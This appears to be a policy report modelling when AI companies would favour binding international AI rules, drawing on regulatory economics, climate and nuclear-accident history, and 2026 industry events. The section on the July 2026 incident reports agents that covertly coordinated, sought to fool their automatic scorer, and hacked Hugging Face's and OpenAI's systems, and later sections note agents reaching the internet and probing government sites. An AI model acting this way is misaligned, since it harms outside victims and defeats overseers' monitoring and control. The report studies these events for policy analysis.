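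| Case | V0 | VR | VD | Company prefers the international rule when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.40 |
| The unregulated business weakens | 85 | 80 | 50 | 0.14 |
| The business weakens equally in all three futures | 85 | 65 | 35 | 0.40 |
| Rivals may cheat | 100 | 68 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Governments may tighten the rule | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0.50 |
| The company has a profitable substitute | 100 | 105 | 50 | Any value |

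In the starting case, the company wants a treaty once it thinks a strict domestic law is more than 40% likely. If V0 then falls to 85, this threshold drops to about 14%, but only if the treaty protects the company from whatever reduced V0. Cheap foreign models that stay outside the treaty would hurt the company in every scenario, so the threshold would remain at 40%.

Doubt about rivals, by contrast, raises the threshold substantially. Suppose the leaders see a 70% chance that foreign rivals will comply, and think their company would be worth only 40 if it obeyed while the rivals cheated. VR is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, and the threshold rises to 0.64. Inspections that raised the chance of compliance to 90% would lower it to 0.48. Verification can therefore change a company's position even when the rule stays the same.

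A company may also worry that its support will lead to a harsher rule than it wanted. Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, calls this "precipitation risk" and found it among oil and gas companies deciding whether to back US limits on methane between 2014 and 2021. In the table, the company thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will tighten the rule until it is worth only 60, which lowers VR to 75. DuPont endorsed a limit on growth but got a harsher rule, a 50% cut.

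With a good enough substitute, VR can exceed V0. The company then gains from the treaty even if p is zero, because the rule creates a market that the company could not create alone. An AI company might be in this position if it earned most of its money from selling thoroughly tested models to cautious customers, and a rule drove out competitors with untested models. But if the company doubts its rivals' compliance as much as before, a VR of 105 falls to 85.5, and it again needs a threat of at least 29%.

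### Which conditions change which terms

The conditions examined in this report affect different parts of the inequality, and some have effects that pull in opposite directions.

| Condition | Main effect | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | Raises p, and lowers V0 if leaders expect more incidents | Governments choose a mild rule or lose interest |
| A company's own evidence of danger | Lowers V0 | Leaders think they can fix the problem themselves |
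| Loss of a lead | Lowers V0 | A rule that freezes capabilities also prevents the company from catching up, which lowers VR |
| Cheap rival models | Lower V0 and VD | The rule does not cover the rivals, so VR falls as well |
| Lawsuits and uninsurable risks | Lower V0 | The company remains equally liable under the rule |
| Conflicting national rules | Lower V0 | The treaty adds another set of duties without replacing any |
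| Reliable verification | Raises VR | Inspectors expose trade secrets |

A company can also try to lower p. Suppose it estimates p at 0.5. Its expected value without a treaty is 75, so it would prefer the treaty, at 80. But if adopting a voluntary code costs it 2 and makes legislators less likely to act, lowering p to 0.3, its expected value without a treaty rises to 83, and it will choose the code. This is one reason to expect voluntary standards whenever regulation looks likely, and why a rising threat of regulation may not lead a company to favor binding rules.

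A company that prefers a treaty may still have little reason to campaign for it. If p is 0.6, the treaty is worth 10 more to the company than the alternative. If the company's public support makes a treaty only 5 percentage points more likely, speaking up is worth 0.5, and a quarrel with customers or the White House could easily outweigh that. A company that expects no treaty can endorse one without giving anything up, or even do so to stall a bill with a better chance of passing. A call for global rules is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants unless the company also sacrifices something.

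### Rules that cost rivals more

The model treats VR and VD as given, but both depend on how much a rule burdens a company's competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome a burden that it shares, comparing this with predatory pricing. A predator sells at a loss until a smaller firm gives up, and can only hope to recover the money later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they cut output at once, and it can raise its price or take their customers even if none of them goes out of business. A mandatory product standard, for example, may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

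Salop and Scheffman's condition for the dominant firm to gain is that the price it can charge for its existing output must rise by more than its average cost does. This is more likely when rivals' costs rise steeply and customers have few alternatives. They also found that, in an industry protected from new entrants, a burden that falls equally on every firm can raise total profits, because prices can rise by more than average costs. In both cases, the extra profit usually comes from consumers through higher prices.

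Rules of this kind still need public support. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, recalled his surprise at meeting industry representatives who feared that he would succeed in removing costly regulations. He explained this by comparing the regulations to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers want them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The Baptists' cause makes it respectable for a politician to give the bootleggers what they want.

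An AI company can play both parts, which makes the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei hard to settle. Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would be less of a burden to it than to its competitors. A sincere company and a calculating one would both have asked for that law. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, but allows that the concern may be genuine.

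### Evidence from climate policy

*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) is the most direct test of the idea that companies support rules to burden competitors. It starts with two firms that sell the same product and lobby one policymaker. Regulation raises both firms' costs, but by different amounts. A firm's own cost increase always reduces its profits, but customers shift to whichever firm has the smaller increase. That firm gains overall only if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

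Suppose production costs nothing and the price starts at 30 and falls by 1 for every unit sold, so that each firm earns 100 before the rule. If the rule adds 1 to one firm's unit cost and 3 to the other's, their profits become about 107 and 69, and the first firm will lobby for it. If it adds 2 and 3, profits fall to about 93 and 75, and both firms will oppose it, because the first firm's advantage in complying is too small to make up for its own added cost.

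Under Kennard's general formula, if there is also one foreign rival that the rule does not cover, a firm gains only if its domestic rival's cost increase is more than three times its own. If the rule covers all three firms, the rivals' average increase only has to exceed 1.5 times the firm's own. So a company with low compliance costs has a reason to want foreign rivals included, apart from any threat of domestic law.

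Kennard's evidence comes from the cap-and-trade bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The study covers American companies listed on stock exchanges, though missing data reduced the sample to 2,722 companies in one analysis and 531 in another. A company counted as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated how much the bill would cost each company's competitors based on how much their local areas relied on coal power or whether those areas had coal reserves.

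Companies whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill, while a company's own exposure to coal made little difference. When competitors' costs were one standard deviation higher, the probability of support was about 70% higher, though that meant a rise only from roughly 0.8% to 1.4%. In the aluminum industry, for example, Alcoa, which got most of its smelting power from hydroelectric dams, promoted the bill, while its competitor Noranda, whose smelter depended on coal power, threatened to move to Mexico.

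The result is a correlation, and location is a rough guide to costs. When Kennard tested whether foreign competition weakens the effect, the results were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Genovese (2019) gives trade more weight, arguing that the cost of cutting pollution shapes an industry's view of global climate agreements mainly when the industry is exposed to trade. AI also differs from aluminum because a limit on capabilities would change what a company can sell, not just what each unit costs to make, so the factor of two should not be applied to AI. The more general point, that companies in the same industry can want opposite things from the same rule, still applies.

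### Strategic and sincere support

*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) combines regulatory pressure with a rule's effect on profits to explain companies' positions on the EU's emissions trading scheme. A company that expects to lose from a rule opposes it when pressure is low and hedges by backing a milder version when pressure is high. A company that expects to gain stays out of the debate when pressure is low and supports the rule when pressure is high. In the terms used here, losing means that VR is below V0, and pressure is p.

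*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) builds on this with a history of American climate politics from the mid-1990s to 2020. It distinguishes strategic support, which a company gives because it expects something worse otherwise, from sincere support, which matches its economic interests. Sincere support usually comes from changes in markets or from policies already in force, and it lasts longer than strategic support, which can turn back into opposition when the politics change. In their account, most large emitters at first opposed climate policy, some later gave mostly strategic support, and a growing number eventually gave sincere support.

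The distinction also clarifies the dispute over DuPont. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right about how much substitutes mattered, VR was close to V0 or above it, and DuPont's support should have continued under a friendlier government. If Parson is right, that support depended on p. DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded around 1980, which favors Parson's account.

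Vormedal and Meckling describe another route. After Germany required catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for the same rule across Europe. Once a domestic law is in force and unlikely to be repealed, p is effectively 1, and the company only has to compare VR with VD. In the starting case above, it would choose the treaty, 80 against 50. A federal AI law of the kind Amodei wants could therefore do more than speeches to build corporate support for a treaty.

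A company whose serious rivals are all in its own country may be an exception. Domestic law might already bind all of those rivals, while a treaty would add foreign inspectors and negotiations the company cannot control. If VD is above VR for that reason, and V0 is above both, no level of threat will make the company prefer the treaty. This is one possible reason for an AI company to ask for national law but not a treaty, though there is no public evidence that any of them has made this calculation.

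### Leaders, staff and investors

So far the model has treated a company as a single decision-maker that cares about its own worth. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. The model can include a leader with such motives. If Amodei counts the risk of catastrophe in an unregulated race as a loss of 25, V0 falls from 100 to 75, and an international rule worth 80 is better at any level of threat. But the numbers then depend on one person's beliefs. He could change his mind or leave the company, and outsiders cannot find his beliefs in its accounts.

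The best available evidence that a company values safety is what it has given up for it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident forced it to. Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay was a real sacrifice. It is evidence that Anthropic would give up something for safety, but it does not show how much more the company would give up or that it would accept a treaty.

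Employees can make staying unregulated less attractive to a company by leaving or by refusing offers. Amodei asks new recruits who came because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to show that they fit in. He also objects that a company that leads in order to set an example pulls its rivals into a faster race. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's September essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, though the timing alone does not show that the resignation influenced him.

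Investors may want something different from either. Drahos found that investors could push oil companies toward methane rules, because they supply capital and vote on directors. AI investors could push against binding rules, because much of what they paid for is future growth. An investor with shares in several AI companies would also gain little from a rule that only moves customers from one to another. Boards have to weigh these demands. Anthropic's board has some legal room to do so because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can consider a stated mission alongside profit.

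Companies also face pressure from others in their industry. Executives told Drahos that they hesitated to break with their peers on one issue because they would need their peers' support on others. A company may therefore publicly oppose a rule it wants, which Drahos calls strategic opposition. In such an industry, observers can infer little from a company's silence, and several companies may change position soon after the first one does.

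### The race as a problem of assurance

What a company gains by slowing down depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes the standard comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. But some companies might prefer to slow down if they were sure the others would. Game theorists call that an assurance game, which has a different remedy.

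Suppose there are two companies, again with invented values. Each is worth 80 if both slow down and 60 if both race, and a company that slows alone is worth 30. The better choice depends on what a company is worth if it races while the other slows. If that value is 70, less than the 80 from slowing together, this is an assurance game, and a company should slow if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. If the value is 95, racing is better however confident the company is that its rival will slow.

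A binding rule can turn the second situation into the first. With a penalty of 20 for racing, a company that races while its rival slows down gets 75, so it would rather slow down too. It still needs to be about 67% sure that its rival will slow down, because slowing alone remains the worst outcome. A treaty for a true prisoner's dilemma therefore needs both penalties, to make racing less attractive than slowing together, and verification, to assure each company that the other is slowing down.

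Statements by companies and their staff fit an assurance game but do not prove that they are in one. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because no company or country can slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. The letter does not ask for a pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) describes the need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay relays Anthropic's statement that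 a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma could also say all of this, since it would like its rivals to slow down. The difference would show only when a rival had verifiably slowed and the company had to choose whether to slow down too or pull ahead.

Assurance also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If five rivals are each 90% likely to slow down, independently, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and one defector may be enough to restart the race. Agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this makes a domestic slowdown inadequate. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would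 allow. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The shorter the slowdown a company thinks is necessary, the less it needs China's agreement, because more of the slowdown fits within the existing lead.

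## Serious incidents and companies' own evidence of danger

Both accidents and a company's own evidence of danger can change its position. A publicly visible accident may raise the threat of regulation for a whole industry, including companies that had nothing to do with it. In the simple model, this mainly raises p. A company's own findings may also persuade its leaders and staff that continuing without rules is worse than they had thought, which mainly lowers V0, even if no legislator has heard of the problem.

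These effects last for different lengths of time. Suppose an accident raises p from 0.3 to 0.5, past the starting case's threshold of 0.4, and half of that increase fades within six months. The company prefers a treaty for only those six months, and most treaties take much longer to negotiate. Private evidence that lowers V0 from 100 to 85 reduces the threshold to 0.14, so the company prefers a treaty even at the original p of 0.3. It keeps preferring one as long as its leaders believe the evidence and think a treaty would reduce the danger. But rivals and governments usually cannot check such evidence, and they may take it for marketing.

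### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on July 20 and disclosed this the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

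The main outside investigation came from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had worked out a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack without any person telling them to.

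OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on their message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the group.

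The investigators' account is independent, but it relies on records that OpenAI supplied. They took no payment and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

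The direct damage was small. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected. Amodei conceded in September that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might be able to take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By early December, fewer than 6 months had passed since his forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

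Anthropic and Meta separately reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Amodei described the incidents elsewhere in the industry as less severe, but argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

### What companies found in their own work

Anthropic had published evidence of recursive self-improvement before the incident. On June 4 it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reports. OpenAI published figures on September 6. Its research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day a person worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August researchers were each running more experiments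 than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and researchers rarely gave them high-level planning. These figures also measure how much work agents do, which may differ from how much faster the models improve, because a researcher can use three extra days of machine labor on experiments that lead nowhere.

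OpenAI's chief scientist drew a stronger conclusion from the company's internal results. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He also reported that monitoring models' written reasoning, OpenAI's main check on them, was becoming less reliable. In his view, no lab understood its systems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

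Pachocki wanted governments to treat international coordination as a top priority. He proposed widely mandated safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Enforcement by international bodies comes closer to a binding international rule than the program OpenAI published two weeks later. But this was one executive's essay, and he did not say which enforcer he preferred.

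His essay also gives reasons to go faster. He wrote that OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. So the same finding can lower V0 for a company that fears losing control and raise it for one that expects to win the race. DuPont's scientists did not face this problem in 1986, because the company could not expect faster growth in CFCs to give it a decisive advantage over its competitors.

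It is easier to judge what the companies did with their evidence than what they believed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on hold for longer. The company cited the July incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. New monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computation needed for the work it covered.

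Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The pause was brief, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after giving these details.

OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent that was supposed to train offline reached the public internet on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company ended that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed and tested its controls. Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the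 pause to those incidents in its headline, but OpenAI attributed it to the failure of its own controls and expected to have to pause again.

Anthropic was slower to accept that it had the same problem. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also had no plan to release an internal model that seemed stronger than its best existing one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI detailed its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training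 too.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of a change in belief, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that advance its models, where they could have been improving its products.

A company would be unlikely to do any of these things if its stated concern were insincere. But a company can pause without wanting a treaty. Each pause was meant to last until the company met a standard it had set for itself, and leaders who think they can fix a problem alone have less reason to accept inspectors. A series of pauses would be more persuasive than one, especially if the problems came back after each fix and rivals gained ground each time.

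### Pressure from staff

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a request for tools to pace automated AI research. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries that evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 soon afterward.

He also quotes a comparison of the number of signatories with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the totals include sales and administrative staff.

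The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders; Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz does not list Altman or Hassabis among the key signatories, and he finds SpaceXAI conspicuously absent.

Many executives signed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The statement may therefore reflect agreement between researchers and executives rather than pressure from one group on the other.

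The signatories agreed on little, however. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. Some individuals went further in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball was unsure whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought failing to plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares of MIRI, who favors a halt, complained that the statement played down the danger of extinction.

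By November some employees were worried about models that already existed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary of the reporting, many employees at both companies believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The companies had around 16,000 employees in total, by LinkedIn's count, so two dozen sources cannot establish how common this view was. Amodei later confirmed part of the story, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

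A company that withholds its best model has already given up some of the income that a binding rule would cost it. This brings V0 closer to VR, and the rule would mostly restrain rivals willing to release similar models. A cautious company therefore has a reason to want the rule even if its leaders care only about profit. This reasoning does not apply if the company uses the unreleased model to build the next one faster, because a rule against that would still cost it a great deal.

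### How far the July incident explains the change

The timing suggests that the incident mattered. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The staff statement came seven days after the disclosure, and Altman had spoken publicly about the pause by the end of that week. In September, Amodei named the incident as one of two things that had convinced him to slow down.

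His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic had raised this concern before the incident. On June 4 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. According to a summary from Fudan University, the pause would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped together, with verification. Six days later Amodei published his request for a binding American law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, OpenAI also spent the first half of June warning that AI was outrunning regulation, though in the same two weeks both companies released their most powerful models and filed to go public.

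The staff statement is weaker evidence than its date suggests. It is about automated AI research and does not mention the attack. By the day of publication, the organizers had over a thousand signatures and several companies were cooperating, so they had probably started before July 21. The news may have helped them recruit. Some signatories referred to recent events, and Nolan thought the incident had caused widespread alarm inside the labs.

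OpenAI called the incident a warning shot but also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, Forlini reports. The company's existing policy would have required it to pause because of Astra's hacking ability, even if no agent had accessed Hugging Face.

Another possible cause, which neither company gave, is that the Trump administration was already restricting frontier models case by case in June and July. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company whose models officials can restrict without a published standard may well prefer a law, though no one has shown that this influenced either company's statements.

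On balance, the incident explains more of OpenAI's change than of Anthropic's. Anthropic had asked for binding national law and a coordinated pause mechanism before the incident. Afterward, Amodei also called for pacing and for talks with authoritarian governments, but his two reasons for this arose within the same few months, so their effects cannot be separated. OpenAI's pauses and Altman's public acceptance of pacing both came after the attack.

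So far, the incident seems to have influenced the companies mainly by changing what people inside them believed. There is less evidence that it did so through the threat of regulation. Members of Congress called for new measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Congressman Lieu has publicized, but Congress had passed nothing by early December. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws might have threatened the companies with regulation, but in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website they instead urged them to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

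### Oil spills and reactor accidents

Older industries have a longer record of how companies respond to disasters. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. In January 1969 seven oil companies signed a voluntary scheme to repay governments for cleaning up spills, unless the tanker owner could show that it was not at fault. They hoped in part to discourage countries from passing separate laws. That November, governments adopted a treaty that made shipowners liable, up to a limit, even when they were not at fault. It took effect in 1975, eight years after the spill.

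American utilities chose self-regulation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but every operator could see that another accident anywhere might close its plants. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and compares their performance. Federal regulators also tightened their rules, but the accident produced no treaty.

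The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. Five months later, governments adopted treaties on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and giving assistance. Neither treaty limited how anyone could build or run a reactor. Governments did not adopt a broader Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it relies on states reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. Operators formed a world association for voluntary inspections in 1989. Many operators belonged to governments, so the industry's position is hard to separate from that of the states.

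A spill can also set back an international agreement. In the 1980s, oil and shipping companies wanted the United States to join an updated version of the liability regime that followed the *Torrey Canyon*. Then the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed its own, stricter law in August 1990 and left the country outside the treaties. The law also required double hulls on tankers in American waters, which many tanker owners had opposed, and it helped bring about a similar international standard for new tankers, which governments adopted in 1992.

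| Event | Companies' response | First national or international rule | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Voluntary compensation scheme after 22 months | Liability treaty after 32 months, in force after 8 years | Companies acted first, with a milder scheme |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Self-regulatory institute after 9 months | New US rules from the following year; no treaty | Companies and the US regulator, in parallel |
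| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary world association after 3 years | Notification and assistance treaties after 5 months; safety treaty after 8 years | Governments |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Opposition to mandatory double hulls | US law after 17 months; international hull standard after 3 years | Congress |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Pauses within weeks; voluntary White House accord after 10 weeks | No new federal law or treaty by early December | Companies, with voluntary measures |

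These disasters are famous partly because rules followed them, so they are weak evidence of how often accidents lead to rules. They suggest that companies can organize voluntary measures faster than most governments can agree on limits. None of the four older cases is a clear example of a leading company asking for a strict treaty because of the accident. The treaties that followed Chernobyl were the quickest and required the least of companies. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, like the one the US and China discussed in September, would be a similarly modest first step.

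### The size and kind of incident that would matter

The number of casualties does not seem to decide whether an accident changes an industry. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet it changed how the nuclear industry ran itself. It probably matters more whether people see an accident as one company's mistake or as something that could happen at any company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was basic practice, Forlini reports. If OpenAI's only failure was not watching its logs closely enough, it needs better monitoring and its competitors need do nothing. Similar failures at several careful companies would be harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

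Harm that crosses a border would also make an international rule more likely. The *Torrey Canyon* was a foreign ship on a reef outside British territorial waters, so British law could not easily deal with another wreck like it. Fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that had no say in Soviet reactor safety. In the July incident, one American company's agents attacked another American company, so American law can address it. If the agents had shut down hospitals in Germany or power stations in China, the German or Chinese government would have had a direct reason to demand limits on American training runs.

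Such an incident could instead make cooperation harder. If agents from an American company damaged Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. If a Chinese model did the damage, Washington might tighten export controls and tell American companies to develop AI faster. An accident with a freely downloadable model would lead to calls to restrict such models. Some frontier companies would welcome those restrictions because they would fall on competitors.

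An incident can also make the company responsible more defensive. It may publish less because admitting fault invites lawsuits. In late May, some OpenAI staff noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. The public learned of the attack partly because Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it. A similar failure with no outside victim could remain known only within the company. It might then change the leaders' beliefs without raising the regulatory threat to anyone else.

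Companies may even conclude from an attack that they should build faster. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown. If so, a company can argue that defenders need stronger models before attackers get them. A treaty that limits capabilities would have to address this argument, perhaps by letting companies use advanced models for security work under supervision.

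An incident would therefore be most likely to move companies toward binding international rules if it caused visible harm in more than one country, had a cause that no single company could fix, and had a fair chance of happening again. It would also need to keep officials' attention for the years that a treaty takes. A very large catastrophe might do all of this, but governments could respond by taking control of the labs, and the companies' preferences would then matter much less.

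### The ozone hole and DuPont's assessment

DuPont came to support a treaty sixteen months after the news of the ozone hole, influenced by both that news and its own scientists' warning about growth in CFC production. The warning did not depend on what had caused the hole. Recursive self-improvement plays a similar part in the AI companies' reasoning, because it would worry Amodei and Pachocki even if the July attack had never happened.

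But EPA's court deadline kept regulation likely even after newspaper coverage faded, so the threat to DuPont did not depend on public alarm alone. AI companies face no such deadline from Congress or a federal regulator. They also have more to lose, because advanced models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business.

DuPont's scientists could also state their conclusion as a specific rule, a freeze on world production, and outsiders could test it against published models. In AI, Anthropic has reported the share of its code that Claude writes, and OpenAI has reported days of agent work per day of human work. A government can't determine from either figure how fast progress can safely go, and outsiders can't yet use the figures to compare the two companies.

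## Losing a lead, as a company or as a country

A company's place in the race probably affects whether it wants limits, but there are opposite predictions about how. A company that has fallen behind may want a limit because it would hold the leader back. A leader may want one that preserves its position, and it can also slow down with less risk of being overtaken, at least while its capability lead is large. A capability lead is how far one company's or country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months.

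Whether a leader keeps its lead depends largely on what the rule restricts. A ceiling on capability or training size, as in MIRI's draft treaty, stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up. A speed limit that slows every company in proportion keeps them in the same order. Mandatory tests cost a small developer more, relative to its income, than a large one. A company that is behind should therefore prefer a ceiling, and a leader should prefer tests or a speed limit.

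A company's lead at home can also differ from its lead over foreign rivals. Suppose an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it alone stops for two months, the American rival passes it. A US law that made both companies stop for two months would prevent this and still leave the company four months ahead of the Chinese developer. The company could sincerely want its American rivals bound and see no need for a treaty that binds the United States. If the Chinese developer were only a month behind, it would take the lead during a pause required only by US law, and the company would have a much stronger reason to want a treaty.

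### How large the leads are

The leads among American companies are short and change hands often. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. At the end of 2025, Google's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152, Anthropic's 150 and xAI's 147. The margins of error for the top three overlapped, so their order was uncertain.

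By mid-July 2026, Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second on another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's statistical analysis, put Google's models behind the best Chinese ones. All three companies have released newer models since.

The national gap has been larger. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about 8 months behind.

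Then, on July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. On the Artificial Analysis index, its score matched what the best American models had reached about a month and a half earlier. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was about five months.

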